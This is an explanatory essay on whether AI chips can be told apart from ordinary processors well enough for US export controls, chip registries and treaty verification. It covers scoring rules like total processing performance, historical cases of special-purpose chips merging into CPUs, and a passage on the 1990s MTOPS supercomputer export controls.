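# Will AI chips stay distinguishable enough for export controls and registries?

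## What export controls and registries require of AI chips

An AI chip is a processor that does the matrix arithmetic of large AI models fast enough to be useful for those models when many of the chips are used together. This definition applies however the maker markets the chip. The best-known AI chips come from the American company Nvidia, which began by making graphics cards for video games. Developers of the leading AI models buy these chips by the tens of thousands and link them in data centres.

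Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence for exports of the fastest AI chips to China. In October 2023 it extended the controls to 43 more countries, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Researchers have proposed going further, with a registry that would record each chip and its owner from the factory onwards, or a treaty under which countries would limit AI development and check each other's hardware.

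Export controls and registries work only if somebody can tell an AI chip from any other chip. That is easy for a data-centre product that draws 700 watts and costs as much as a car. It is harder for a gaming card, or for an ordinary server processor whose designer has added the same kind of circuitry. AI developers don't have to keep using only the products that are easy to identify.

### What the chips do

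A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, stores what it has learned as numbers called weights. To run the network, a computer arranges the weights in grids (matrices) and multiplies them by other grids that represent the input. It calculates each entry in the result by repeatedly multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running total, a step called a multiply-accumulate. The headline speed of an AI processor reflects how many multiply-accumulate units it has at a given precision, according to Qualcomm (2025), a maker of phone processors. Speed on "dense" matrices is speed when most or all of the entries are non-zero, so the chip cannot save time by skipping zeros.

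A CPU, the general-purpose processor that runs ordinary software, can do all of this, but slowly, because most of its silicon is used to get through varied instructions quickly and only a little to do the same calculation many times at once. A GPU, or graphics processor, uses most of its silicon for repeated calculations. Drawing a picture means repeating one calculation for millions of pixels, and the thousands of simple cores that do this also suit neural networks.

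Nvidia then added matrix units, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, to its GPUs. The H100 is the data-centre GPU that became the standard example in this field. On 16-bit numbers, its general cores perform about 120 trillion operations a second and its matrix units about 1,000 trillion, roughly eight times as many (Nvidia, 2022).

Low precision accounts for much of the rest of an AI chip's speed. Scientific simulations usually need 64-bit numbers, but neural networks can use 16-bit or even 8-bit ones, and each halving of the length halves the storage and roughly doubles the speed. The largest models need far more arithmetic than one chip can supply, so the H100 has its own links to neighbouring chips, which carry 900 gigabytes a second, seven times as much as the standard slot in a server. Up to 256 H100s can work as one group over these links, and slower networks join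 the groups into clusters.

The H100 is called a graphics processor, but only two of its 66 processing clusters can draw graphics. Gaming GPUs have full graphics circuitry, and recent ones also have matrix units. Gaming GPUs typically lack the H100's fast link to other chips and its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked in layers beside the processor and supplies data much faster than ordinary memory. The two kinds of chip therefore differ more in the proportions of their circuitry and in their packaging than in the type of arithmetic they do.

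CPUs have traditionally been less like AI chips, and US export law rates them by a different measure. AMD's (2026) compliance tables for its EPYC server processors list their Adjusted Peak Performance, which counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or longer. Improvements in a CPU's 8-bit or 16-bit matrix arithmetic would therefore not change this figure.

### Why policymakers settled on hardware

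*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024) makes the standard case for governing AI through its hardware. Its nineteen authors included researchers at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. AI development needs data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power, or "compute". The paper argues that compute is the one a government can control, because of four properties.

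Compute is detectable because a large AI system runs on tens of thousands of chips, in buildings that can cover several football fields, and needs its own power and cooling. The paper calculates that a machine of 20,000 H100s announced by Amazon's cloud business would draw more than 25 megawatts before networking, storage and cooling. It also cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023.

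Computing power is excludable because whoever physically holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Two users also cannot have the same computing time. Data and algorithms lack these properties. Anyone can copy a published method for free, and the paper cites the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Quantifiability is the simplest of the four. People can count chips and measure specifications such as operations per second, memory size, memory bandwidth and the speed of links to other chips, but they can't quantify a research team's talent in the same way.

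The supply chain for AI chips is concentrated in a few firms. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had roughly 90% of the contract market for chips at the 10-nanometre generation and below. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPU designs.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties. They rate data and algorithms low on detectability, talent low on quantifiability, and finished models low on both. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and the researchers favour governing AI through compute, though they acknowledge its weak points. Some data centres may sit underground or inside other industrial plants, and finding a data centre does not reveal whether it runs AI. Compute would also become harder to detect if developers learned to train one model across many scattered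 sites.

In a footnote, the paper defines "AI chips" as "data center-grade, high-end chips targeted at AI use cases". The four properties therefore describe a class of hardware that someone has already separated from other chips. Computing power in general is not especially detectable, since every office has some, and the factories that make AI chips also make processors for phones and laptops. Sastry and colleagues also recommend leaving small-scale and non-AI computing alone to protect privacy, which a regulator can do only if it can reliably tell which chips are AI chips.

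*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey by a computer engineer at the University of Chester, still gives the first three properties as the rationale for the whole field, but treats the fourth as temporary. Chip manufacturing is concentrated now, but governments have less and less time to use that concentration to get monitoring built into hardware. Ansari adopts an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be present in enough of the chips in use. Ansari also points out that export controls provide no way to check what a buyer does with a chip or whether it has moved on to a third country. Regulators in the EU, the US and the UK have relied on computing figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

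### Classify, identify, detect

People who say that AI chips are distinguishable may mean that the chips can be classified, identified or detected. Classifying a chip means deciding from its properties whether the rules cover it. Identifying a chip means telling it apart from other units of the same model, for example by a serial number. Detecting chips means finding out where they are running, possibly against the owner's wishes.

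In practice, a regulator can have one of these abilities without the others. A gaming card with a legible serial number may still be hard to classify. An inspector might locate a large data centre from its power lines but learn little about whether it is used for AI, because more than 80% of the electricity that data centres use goes to other work.

Export controls require classification because an exporter has to determine, before shipping a product, whether its specifications and destination mean it needs a licence. Exporters can comply without the other two abilities, but catching smugglers afterwards takes both. A registry requires classification to determine which chips belong in it, and identification to tell individual chips apart. Without identification, an owner could show inspectors the same chip twice, and nobody could tell which unit was missing.

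Treaty verification needs all three. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the most detailed treatment. It considers a scenario in which the United States and China each check that the other is not secretly training a very large model, and the state being checked is well funded and trying to cheat. Inspectors would locate the computing hardware, rule out facilities that could not support a large training run, and then verify what the remaining ones are doing. Ruling out facilities depends on distinguishing AI chips from other chips.

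Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably detect hidden sites. A data centre with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and around 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity. If developers can split a 100,000-chip training run across twenty sites of 5,000 chips, each site is small enough for a state to hide. Inspectors could not rely on the hardware's appearance either, because AI chips "are not particularly physically distinct". Scher and Thiergart would therefore rather track chips from the factory, where fewer than twenty plants matter, than search for data centres.

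This seems right, but it depends on deciding at the factory which chips to track, and a chip outside the definition used there never enters the system. Scher and Thiergart defer to the criteria in US export law for that definition, so a treaty built on their plan would inherit whatever flaws the export-control test has.

### How US rules score a chip

BIS rewrote its test in October 2023, in the rule that appears as the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The relevant entry in the US control list is 3A090, which defines advanced AI chips, and it turns mainly on two numbers. The more important is total processing performance, or TPP:

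TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

The exporter calculates this score for every number format the chip supports, using the chip's speed on dense matrices, and takes the highest result. Multiplying by the bit length puts the formats on a common scale. A chip that does twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long gets the same score for both formats, which is reasonable because it is processing the same amount of data.

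Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 gives 1,979 trillion operations a second for 16-bit numbers. That figure relies on a feature that skips zeros, which doubles the apparent speed of the matrix units. The dense figure, which excludes this feature, is about 990 trillion.

| Number format | Dense speed (trillion operations per second) | Bit length | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating point | 67 | 64 | 4,288 |
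| 16-bit floating point | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 |
| 8-bit floating point | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |

The TPP of the H100 is therefore about 15,800. Calculating it from the headline speed would give double that figure, and calculating it from the chip's speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which traditional supercomputing uses, would give little more than a quarter of it.

TPP alone has a weakness. A buyer refused one big chip can buy several smaller ones, and a threshold low enough to catch the smaller ones would also catch old data-centre products and gaming cards that BIS had no wish to control. The second number, performance density, deals with this:

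Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's advanced logic, in square millimetres

"Advanced" here means made with the three-dimensional transistors that manufacturers use at the 16-nanometre generation and below. According to CSET, the area includes on-chip caches but not separate memory stacks. The H100's logic die measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4. Modern chips do more arithmetic per square millimetre than older ones, so a small modern chip has a high performance density even when its total performance is modest. The H100 is at more than three times the main threshold on both measures.

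The numbers are mostly fixed physical facts, but CSET describes some complications. Manufacturers often switch off part of a chip during testing and packaging, which can change its TPP before it is sold. The H100 uses 132 of the 144 processing blocks on its die, and would score about 17,300 if all of them ran at its current clock speed. The rules also add up the performance of all the chips on a circuit board, so that nobody can avoid the controls by mounting several weaker chips side by side.

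Besides the two numbers, the test depends on whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centres. BIS can check for a high-speed connection socket or read the press release. Because this part of the definition concerns the seller's intent, two chips with identical computing performance can be classified differently.

### What the score leaves out

TPP does not measure memory, which can matter more than arithmetic when running a model. A chatbot produces its answer one word or part of a word at a time, and in a conventional model the chip must read every weight again for each piece. A model with 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes, which fits in the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. The chip reads that memory at 3.35 terabytes a second, so it can make at most about 48 full passes through the model per second, however fast its matrix units are.

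A pass takes roughly 140 billion operations, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. The H100 can do these in about 0.07 milliseconds, but reading the weights takes 21 milliseconds, so with a single user the arithmetic hardware would be idle more than 99% of the time.

Operators recover much of the waste by answering many users in the same pass, so the chip reads the weights once for all of them. The number of users is limited because each conversation needs its own working memory, and in this example only 10 gigabytes are left. Training also processes a large batch of text each time the chip reads the weights, so a score for arithmetic speed suits training better than it suits running a model for a few people who want quick answers.

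Nvidia's H100 NVL, a version of the same chip for standard servers, has a TPP of about 13,400, some 16% below the main version's. But its memory is faster, at 3.9 terabytes a second, so it could make about 55 passes a second through the 70-gigabyte model, more than the main version could.

### Doubts about the definition

Researchers have noted that the category of AI chips is less clearly defined than these policies need. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists as unsolved which hardware properties best indicate that a chip suits training or running AI models, and how these differ from what scientific, business or casual users of powerful hardware need. It names throughput, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of links between chips as candidates, but nobody has settled how much weight each should carry. Another open question is how much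 efficiency a developer loses by using many weak chips in place of a few strong ones with the same total speed. If the loss is small, a threshold on the single chip does little to limit developers.

Most frontier AI work uses specialised hardware today, but Scher and Thiergart caution that this may change. If people could pool gaming GPUs for a large training run, as cryptocurrency miners have pooled their machines, inspectors would have to monitor consumer hardware, which would raise privacy concerns. They think whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice an effort on that scale. They leave the question of which chips should count to later work because it depends on technical advances that are hard to predict.

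How serious this is depends on who is trying to get around the rules. A company that competes on cost has a strong reason to keep buying chips with an eightfold advantage in matrix arithmetic, and while that advantage lasts, commercial demand does much to keep AI chips distinct from other chips. A government that has decided to break a treaty can tolerate considerable inefficiency. Scher and Thiergart assume a 30% penalty for splitting up a training run and judge it well within such a government's budget.

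The AI chip category could also fail without any change by AI developers, if chip designers put matrix units into more and more ordinary processors. Each chip would still have a serial number and each data centre a power bill, but the definition would have to either cover ordinary computers or exclude some capable AI hardware.

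## Maths coprocessors, graphics chips and Bitcoin miners: when special-purpose chips merge with ordinary ones

Chip designers have already merged one kind of accelerator into the CPU. An accelerator is a chip or unit that specialises in one kind of computation and works beside a CPU. In the 1980s, people who wanted their personal computers to calculate quickly with fractions bought a second chip, called a maths coprocessor. By the mid-1990s nearly every new processor contained the same circuits, and shops no longer sold the second chip. Graphics chips stayed separate at the expensive end of the market, and Bitcoin mining chips became so specialised that they can do nothing else.

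### The maths coprocessor and the physics card

Computers store fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, which works like scientific notation, with some digits and an exponent. Intel's 8086 processor, from 1978, had no circuits for this arithmetic, so programs had to do each floating-point multiplication in many steps using whole numbers. In 1980 Intel announced the 8087, a coprocessor that executed a program's floating-point instructions while the main processor handled the rest.

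Intel's 8087 maths coprocessor had 65,000 transistors, more than twice as many as the 8086, the main processor it worked with. Putting both on one chip would have more than tripled the main processor's transistor count, and every buyer would have paid for the addition, including those who used their computers only to write letters. Computer makers instead left an empty socket beside the main processor, and engineers who needed an 8087 added one. By 1989 Intel could fit about 1.2 million transistors on its new processor, the 486. A unit the size of the 8087 would have used about 5% of them, so Intel built floating-point arithmetic into the chip.

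Before the merger, anyone could recognise a maths coprocessor from its part number, which ended in 87, or from its socket. Afterwards neither was much use. In 1991 Intel brought out the 486SX at $258, which was a 486 with its floating-point unit disabled. Owners who later wanted the unit could buy a "coprocessor", the 487SX, but this was a complete 486 that took over all the work from the original chip. Intel also sold RapidCAD, a $499 upgrade for older machines, as a pair of chips. A 486 went in the main socket, and a dummy chip that only supplied an error signal went in the coprocessor socket. By then a 1985 rule about maths coprocessors would have been useless, while a rule about floating-point speed would still have worked, though its threshold would have needed to rise every few years to avoid covering every new computer.

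The physics card disappeared by another route, when its function became software running on graphics cards. Ageia, a company that started in 2002, designed a chip to calculate how objects in video games fall, collide and break, and sold it on a plug-in card from 2006. Few games used it, and serious players already owned graphics cards that could do many calculations in parallel. Nvidia bought Ageia in February 2008 and within months had Ageia's software, PhysX, running on its own GPUs, without needing to copy Ageia's circuits. Nvidia still maintains PhysX as a software library and released a version as recently as October 2026.

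### The graphics chip

Early PC graphics chips, including the one on Nvidia's first GeForce card in 1999, applied the same steps in the same order every time, though game programmers could move a light or choose a texture. From 2001 Nvidia let programmers write short programs for some of the steps, but its chips still had one group of processors for the corners of shapes and another for pixels. A scene with simple shapes and many pixels left the first group idle. In November 2006 the GeForce 8 series replaced both groups with a single pool of identical processors.

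*Fixed-Function vs. Programmable Logic*, an article on the graphics-hardware enthusiast site Beyond3D, explains why such mergers happen. Once circuits are programmable, a designer can combine them. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how busy the separate units would be and how much efficiency they gain from specialising. A unit that would be idle most of the time usually isn't worth its own silicon.

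In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that lets programmers use a GPU for calculations other than graphics. Until then they had to write such calculations as graphics operations, and few did. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet, trained on two GeForce gaming cards, won the main image-recognition contest with an error rate of 16.4%, against 25.8% for the best entry a year earlier. By 2017 Nvidia estimated that a GPU ran AlexNet at least 35 times as fast as a CPU did, according to *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021), an economic analysis of why computing is splitting into separate kinds of hardware.

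AI then made GPUs more specialised again. Nvidia first added matrix units, which it calls tensor cores, to a data-centre GPU in 2017, and then to gaming cards in 2018. The two product lines also diverged, as data-centre GPUs gained high-bandwidth memory and fast links and lost most of their graphics circuitry.

At the bottom of the market, GPUs merged with CPUs during the same years, as maths coprocessors had earlier. In 2011 Intel began selling mainstream processors with a small GPU on the same piece of silicon, and most office computers now have no separate graphics chip. Buyers who need more performance still use separate chips, which have become bigger, hotter and more expensive.

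### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin, a digital currency launched in January 2009, pays people to repeat one calculation an enormous number of times. A mining computer takes a block of recent transactions, adds a trial number and runs the result twice through SHA-256, a function whose output (a hash) looks random. If the hash is below a target, the computer's owner earns new coins. Otherwise the computer tries another number. After every 2,016 blocks the system adjusts the target so that somebody succeeds about every ten minutes, however much hardware is mining.

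*The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware* (Taylor, 2017) traces miners' move from CPUs to specialised chips. GPU mining software appeared in September 2010, followed in June 2011 by software for FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can rearrange after manufacture. The first chips built only to mine Bitcoin went into use in January 2013.

| Hardware | Billion hashes per second | Watts | Joules per billion hashes |
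|---|---|---|---|
| CPU: Intel Core i7-990X, six cores | 0.033 | 130 | about 3,900 |
| GPU: AMD Radeon 7970 | 0.675 | about 200 | about 300 |
| FPGA: board with four chips | 0.86 | 39 | 45 |
| Mining chip, 2013: Block Erupter USB stick | 0.33 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| Mining machine, 16-nanometre chips: Antminer S9 | 13,500 | 1,323 | 0.098 |

All these figures come from Taylor or are calculated from Taylor's numbers, except the CPU's wattage, which is Intel's rating. Taylor's CPU was running above its rated speed, so it used more energy than that rating implies. The Antminer S9 used about 1/3,000 as much energy per hash as the GPU.

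Bitcoin's blocks are produced at a fixed rate, so whenever some miners installed better chips, the system made the target harder for everyone and each older machine brought in fewer coins. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price in Taylor's comparison, a GPU uses about $1.44 of electricity a day for each billion hashes per second, while an S9 uses about a twentieth of a cent. Once enough mining chips were running, a GPU's share of the coins was worth less than the electricity it used, and owners unplugged it. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which tracks Bitcoin's electricity use, has listed more than 100 models of mining chip released since 2013.

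Better GPUs never closed the gap. The slide deck *Crypto Capex Carbon* compares an Nvidia RTX 3090, a top gaming card from 2020, with a mining machine of the same year. The mining machine computes about 2,600 times as many hashes per joule and nearly 10,000 times as many per dollar of purchase price. MiningBoard's *Bitcoin mining hardware*, a trade site's timeline, puts a current machine at about 0.009 joules per billion hashes. That is some 830 times better than the 2013 USB stick. (The site gives 827,000 because of a unit error.)

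Developing a mining chip was also cheap. Butterfly Labs, an early maker, faced a cost of about $500,000 for the masks a factory uses to print a design on silicon. Its rival ASICMiner raised roughly $160,000 by selling shares online and had its own chips running within six months.

Mining chips would be very easy to regulate because they do one thing, and anybody can check that they do nothing else. AI chips are unlikely to become that narrow. AI developers keep changing the structure of their models, so they need programmable chips, whereas miners always compute the same function, SHA-256. Mining trials also need almost no memory and no communication with one another, while the chips in a training run must constantly exchange results.

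The same difference limits what we can infer from the GPU stage of mining about pooling consumer hardware for AI. Miners connected five gaming cards to one cheap motherboard, filled racks with these machines, and moved to warehouses when their homes could not supply enough power. Amateurs built industrial-scale operations from consumer GPUs, but mining needed no fast links between the cards.

### Why the same function moves in and out

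Graphics engineers noticed the pattern early. In *On the Design of Display Processors* (1968), T. H. Myer and Ivan Sutherland described designing a processor to drive a computer screen. They kept adding useful features until it had become a full computer, then felt it needed a helper processor of its own. They called this the "wheel of reincarnation". The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, describes a full turn of the wheel, in which designers move a function out of the CPU for speed, the new device grows more general, and somebody decides that two processors are wasteful and folds the function back into the CPU. According to the glossary, floating-point hardware has gone through one or two turns and graphics through several.

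If AI hardware follows the wheel of reincarnation, matrix arithmetic will end up inside the CPU. Programmers disagree about whether the wheel still turns. Rob Pike, a Unix developer, wrote in March 2023 that its bearings seemed to have "rusted solid" about a decade earlier. Ruizendaal (2023) replied to Pike on a Unix history mailing list in *Origins of the frame buffer device*, and thought the history of graphics chips since 1970 showed the wheel still turning. Minnich (2023), in *the wheel of reincarnation goes sideways*, suggested that it now runs backwards, with general-purpose computing moving into the special device. Minnich's example was a wireless modem chip that ran Linux on four processor cores of its own. AMD's MI300A of 2023, which packages 24 CPU cores with a large GPU and shared high-bandwidth memory, fits Minnich's version well. But the wheel doesn't specify when or under what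 conditions a function should move, so almost any outcome can be made to fit it.

Tsugio Makimoto, an engineer who had worked on semiconductors at Hitachi, observed in 1987 that the industry swung between standard and custom chips about every ten years. Custom chips perform better, use less power and cost less per unit, while standard chips cost less upfront, reach the market sooner and can adapt to change. When the industry moves too far toward one type, demand for the advantages of the other reverses the trend. In *Implications of Makimoto's Wave* (Makimoto, 2013), he forecast that 2017 to 2027 would be a standardising decade, because chips would become too complex for custom design to be economical in many applications, and makers would turn to flexible chips that combine several types of unit.

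For AI this was about half right. Nvidia's data-centre GPU is a flexible chip with several types of unit, and Nvidia sells the same model to everyone. But Google and other large buyers also designed their own AI processors in those years, and Semiconductor Engineering's *The Other Side Of Makimoto's Wave* describes a "huge resurgence" of custom hardware. The forces Makimoto names are real enough, but they don't seem to follow a ten-year cycle, at least for buyers large enough to ignore the up-front cost of designing a chip.

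A stronger explanation starts with the CPU. Hennessy (2019), a computer architect at Stanford, calculated that microprocessors had improved by a factor of about 1.4 a year for more than 40 years, a gain of roughly a million. Much of this rested on Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors use proportionally less power. A transistor's power depends on its switching frequency, its capacitance and the square of its voltage. Shrinking it to 70% of its width used to cut capacitance and voltage by 30% each and let it switch about 1.4 times as fast. Its power halved, so twice as many transistors fitted in the same area without giving off more heat. Around 2004 designers could no longer lower the voltage much. At constant voltage, the same shrink leaves each transistor's power unchanged and doubles the heat per square millimetre.

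CPU makers therefore stopped raising clock speeds, and CPUs stopped overtaking special-purpose chips. An accelerator with a tenfold lead loses it in under six years if CPUs improve by 48% a year, but keeps it for about thirty years if they improve by 8%. On this account, AI chips should stay separate for as long as CPU progress stays slow, and there is no regular cycle that would return the industry to general-purpose chips.

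### When a market can pay for its own chip

Thompson and Spanuth turned this into a break-even calculation. A buyer can have one specialised chip or spend the same money on a series of CPUs, each better than the last. The specialised chip wins if:

Speed advantage over today's CPU ≥ ((1 + g)^T − 1) ÷ (T × ln(1 + g))

Here g is the yearly improvement in CPUs, and T is how many years of CPUs the price of one specialised chip would buy. The right-hand side is the average speed of those CPUs over those T years, as a multiple of today's speed.

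The price depends on how many chips the maker sells, since the design cost is the same whether it sells a thousand or a million. Thompson and Spanuth assume that either chip costs $50 to manufacture, that a CPU has another $50 of fixed costs, and that its owner keeps it for four years. Designing a specialised chip costs $30 million on an older manufacturing process.

Suppose the specialised chip sells 100,000 units and each one costs $350, of which $300 is design and $50 is manufacturing. The same money would buy three and a half CPUs at $100 each, enough for 14 years if each lasts four. If CPUs improve by 48% a year, as their performance per dollar did from 2000 to 2004, their average speed over those 14 years is about 44 times today's, so the specialised chip would have to be at least 44 times as fast as today's CPU to be worth buying. If they improve by 8% a year, the rate from 2008 to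 2013, the average is 1.8 times today's, and a chip twice as fast as today's CPU is worth buying.

| Speed advantage of the specialised chip | Units needed when CPUs improve 48% a year | Units needed when CPUs improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |

The direction of the table's results is more reliable than the exact figures. At 15,000 units, each specialised chip costs as much as about 82 years' worth of CPUs, which is longer than anyone plans for. The table also leaves out the cost of rewriting software, which raises every threshold.

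The model does explain the Bitcoin miners. The number of chips needed to break even is proportional to the design cost, so with Butterfly Labs' $500,000 instead of $30 million, a hundredfold advantage pays off after about 250 chips. The real figure would be higher because masks are only part of the cost.

With the 35-fold speed-up that Nvidia estimated for AI in 2017 and CPU improvement of 8% a year, the break-even point is about 18,000 chips. It rises to roughly 49,000 with the $80 million that Thompson and Spanuth give for a leading-edge design in 2018. Amazon's 20,000-chip H100 machine would exceed the lower figure on its own. Design costs have risen a lot since 2018, but a market in which individual customers order tens of thousands of chips at a time can cover them. Users too small to justify a chip of their own can rent one, because cloud companies buy the hardware and spread its cost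 over many customers.

### Both directions at once

According to Thompson and Spanuth, specialised hardware does best when a job splits into many parallel calculations, follows a regular pattern, needs little precision and reads memory rarely relative to the amount of arithmetic it does. Matrix multiplication for AI easily meets the first three conditions, but memory is the difficulty, as the H100 example showed.

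An ordinary CPU's greatest weakness for AI is how slowly it reads memory. A 2016 server CPU that Thompson and Spanuth use for comparison reads 76.8 gigabytes a second, so it could make about one pass a second through a 70-gigabyte model, however good its matrix unit. The H100 could make 48. Newer server CPUs read memory several times faster than the 2016 one, but to match the H100 a designer would have to add high-bandwidth memory, which costs much more than ordinary memory and would be of little use to the owner of a web server or an office computer.

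Power use also favours keeping AI chips separate from ordinary processors. Buyers of an H100 accept the cooling that its 700 watts require because the chip is busy all day, but few buyers of ordinary processors would. In a large data centre, even a modest gain in work per joule saves enough electricity to help pay for a separate design.

Designers can still put small matrix units into ordinary processors. Multiplying 8-bit numbers takes very little circuitry. Most of the energy a CPU uses goes on fetching instructions and moving data, so one instruction that starts hundreds of multiplications is far more efficient than hundreds of separate instructions. If a matrix unit takes up 5% of a processor that costs $50 to make, it adds about $2.50 per chip, against $300 of design cost for each separate accelerator in the 100,000-unit example. Thompson and Spanuth's model compares a CPU with a separate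 chip and leaves out this cheaper option, so it is of little use for the low end of the market. Phone makers took this option years ago. By 2018 general-purpose cores covered less than a fifth of an iPhone's main chip, and the rest included a "neural engine" for AI.

The presence of a matrix unit is therefore already a poor test for AI chips in a control list, and it will get worse. Quantitative tests, such as arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth and link speed, should keep separating the top of the market from the rest for as long as commercial buyers pay for all of these together and ordinary buyers don't.

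The weak point in that reasoning is its assumption that buyers can choose. Thompson and Spanuth's customer picks whichever hardware does most for the price. But engineers in a country that cannot buy separate accelerators may find a CPU with large matrix units and high-bandwidth memory attractive, even if no commercial customer would want one. China already has a supercomputer built only from CPUs that can do AI arithmetic.

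## The supercomputer export controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried once before to control computer exports by speed. From August 1991 to April 2006, exporters rated each computer in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second, and needed a licence to sell one above a limit that depended on the buyer's country. The government raised the limit nearly a thousandfold between 1993 and 2002. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, calls the control of individual machines "ineffective".

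When the controls began, supercomputers were easy to tell apart from other computers. Cray Research started selling them in the mid-1970s. Their custom-built vector processors applied one instruction to a whole row of numbers, while ordinary scalar processors needed a separate instruction for each calculation. Nuclear weapons designers wanted them because a country with data from past tests can replace some further tests with simulations. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main manufacturers, agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, judges that this worked until the mid- to late 1980s. Supercomputers were large, manufacturers built few of them, and buyers needed years of support from the maker, so it was hard to get or run one in secret.

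Then cheaper kinds of computer reached similar speeds. American manufacturers, who were losing sales to European and Japanese rivals, lobbied for a written definition of a supercomputer, hoping it would exempt any computer below the threshold from the supercomputer controls. In 1988 Congress set the threshold at 160 million floating-point operations per second.

### A number for every computer

MTOPS ratings came from a formula called Composite Theoretical Performance, which took the fastest rate at which each processor could in theory produce results, counted arithmetic on short numbers as well as long ones, and combined all the processors in a machine into one figure. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006), a rating for export control has to be easy to work out, independent of software and open to government audit.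 MTOPS met these needs at first, but officials, manufacturers and academics who reviewed it in December 1997 found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two.

In 1992 the Commerce Department defined a high-performance computer as one above 195 MTOPS, about thirty times the speed of an Intel 386, the processor in many personal computers of the time. In 1993 the Clinton administration raised the definition of a supercomputer to 2,000 MTOPS. According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report, Japan objected that the United States had acted alone and raised its own definition only to 1,500 MTOPS. The report also gives 1,500 MTOPS as the American licensing level from 1994.

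In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Rule from January 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Australia | No licence needed |
| 2 | South America, South Korea, Poland, South Africa | Licence above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel | Licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military users and above 7,000 for civilians |
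| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea | Almost no exports |

Most of the later argument was about tier 3, where the limit rose five more times in under three years.

| Announced | Tier 3 limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| July 1999 | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian |
| February 2000 | 20,000 civilian |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all users |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

Most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. They were 30 to 60 times as fast as the slowest "high-performance computer" of 1992. If the government had kept its 1996 limits, American companies would have needed a licence to sell many desktops to a Chinese university, and nearly any desktop to the Chinese army.

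Raising the limit freed computers from the controls even though they could still do the military work the controls were meant to hinder. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray rated at 958 MTOPS, and a computer of that speed was still just as good for designing aircraft in 2002.

### Why the line kept moving

Part of the cause was that CPUs were improving quickly. Makers of workstations and servers used mass-produced microprocessors, and each new generation came closer to the performance of custom-built vector machines. Manufacturers also put more processors in each computer. The limit of 190,000 MTOPS was based on a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, each rated at 6,500.

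Clustering weakened the controls more than faster chips did. A cluster is a group of networked computers that divide one problem between them, and a buyer can assemble it after delivery from machines that need no licence. By 1999 people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available components. In late 2000 the tier 3 limit was still 28,000 MTOPS, and manufacturers were about to release a four-processor computer rated at about 24,000. None of these computers would need a licence, and the ratings of three add up to 72,000. GAO warned against adding ratings this way, because the sum leaves out the time a cluster spends handing out tasks and exchanging intermediate results.

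The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, estimated in February 2000 that clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers. Linking the machines added only 10 to 30% to their cost. Much of the software was free, and universities around the world taught people how to program clusters. One of GAO's two photographs of clusters came from a research centre in India, a tier 3 country.

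Running a cluster was harder than building one. Without a manufacturer's software to schedule hundreds of jobs and move their data, staff had to do that work by hand, though labour was cheap in India and China. Some problems were also hard to split into parts that could run in parallel, and some battlefield uses needed answers faster than a cluster could give them. Controls on single machines could still have mattered in those cases, but the government did not identify the applications.

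### The argument over the increases

*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, made the main case for loosening the controls. It judged which computers the government could still control by their speed, their size, how easily users could upgrade them, how many the makers had sold and through whom, and the price of the cheapest version. The study considered a computer uncontrollable once keeping track of it cost more than government and industry would pay. It predicted that this would happen about two years after a model went on open sale, when the first customers replaced their machines and the maker lost track of the old ones.

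On this basis, the Stanford researchers judged that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable in 1995, and that machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. They thought enforcing a limit below 7,000 would cost too much, become less effective over time, and discredit export controls in general. The government accordingly set its civilian limit for tier 3 at 7,000 MTOPS.

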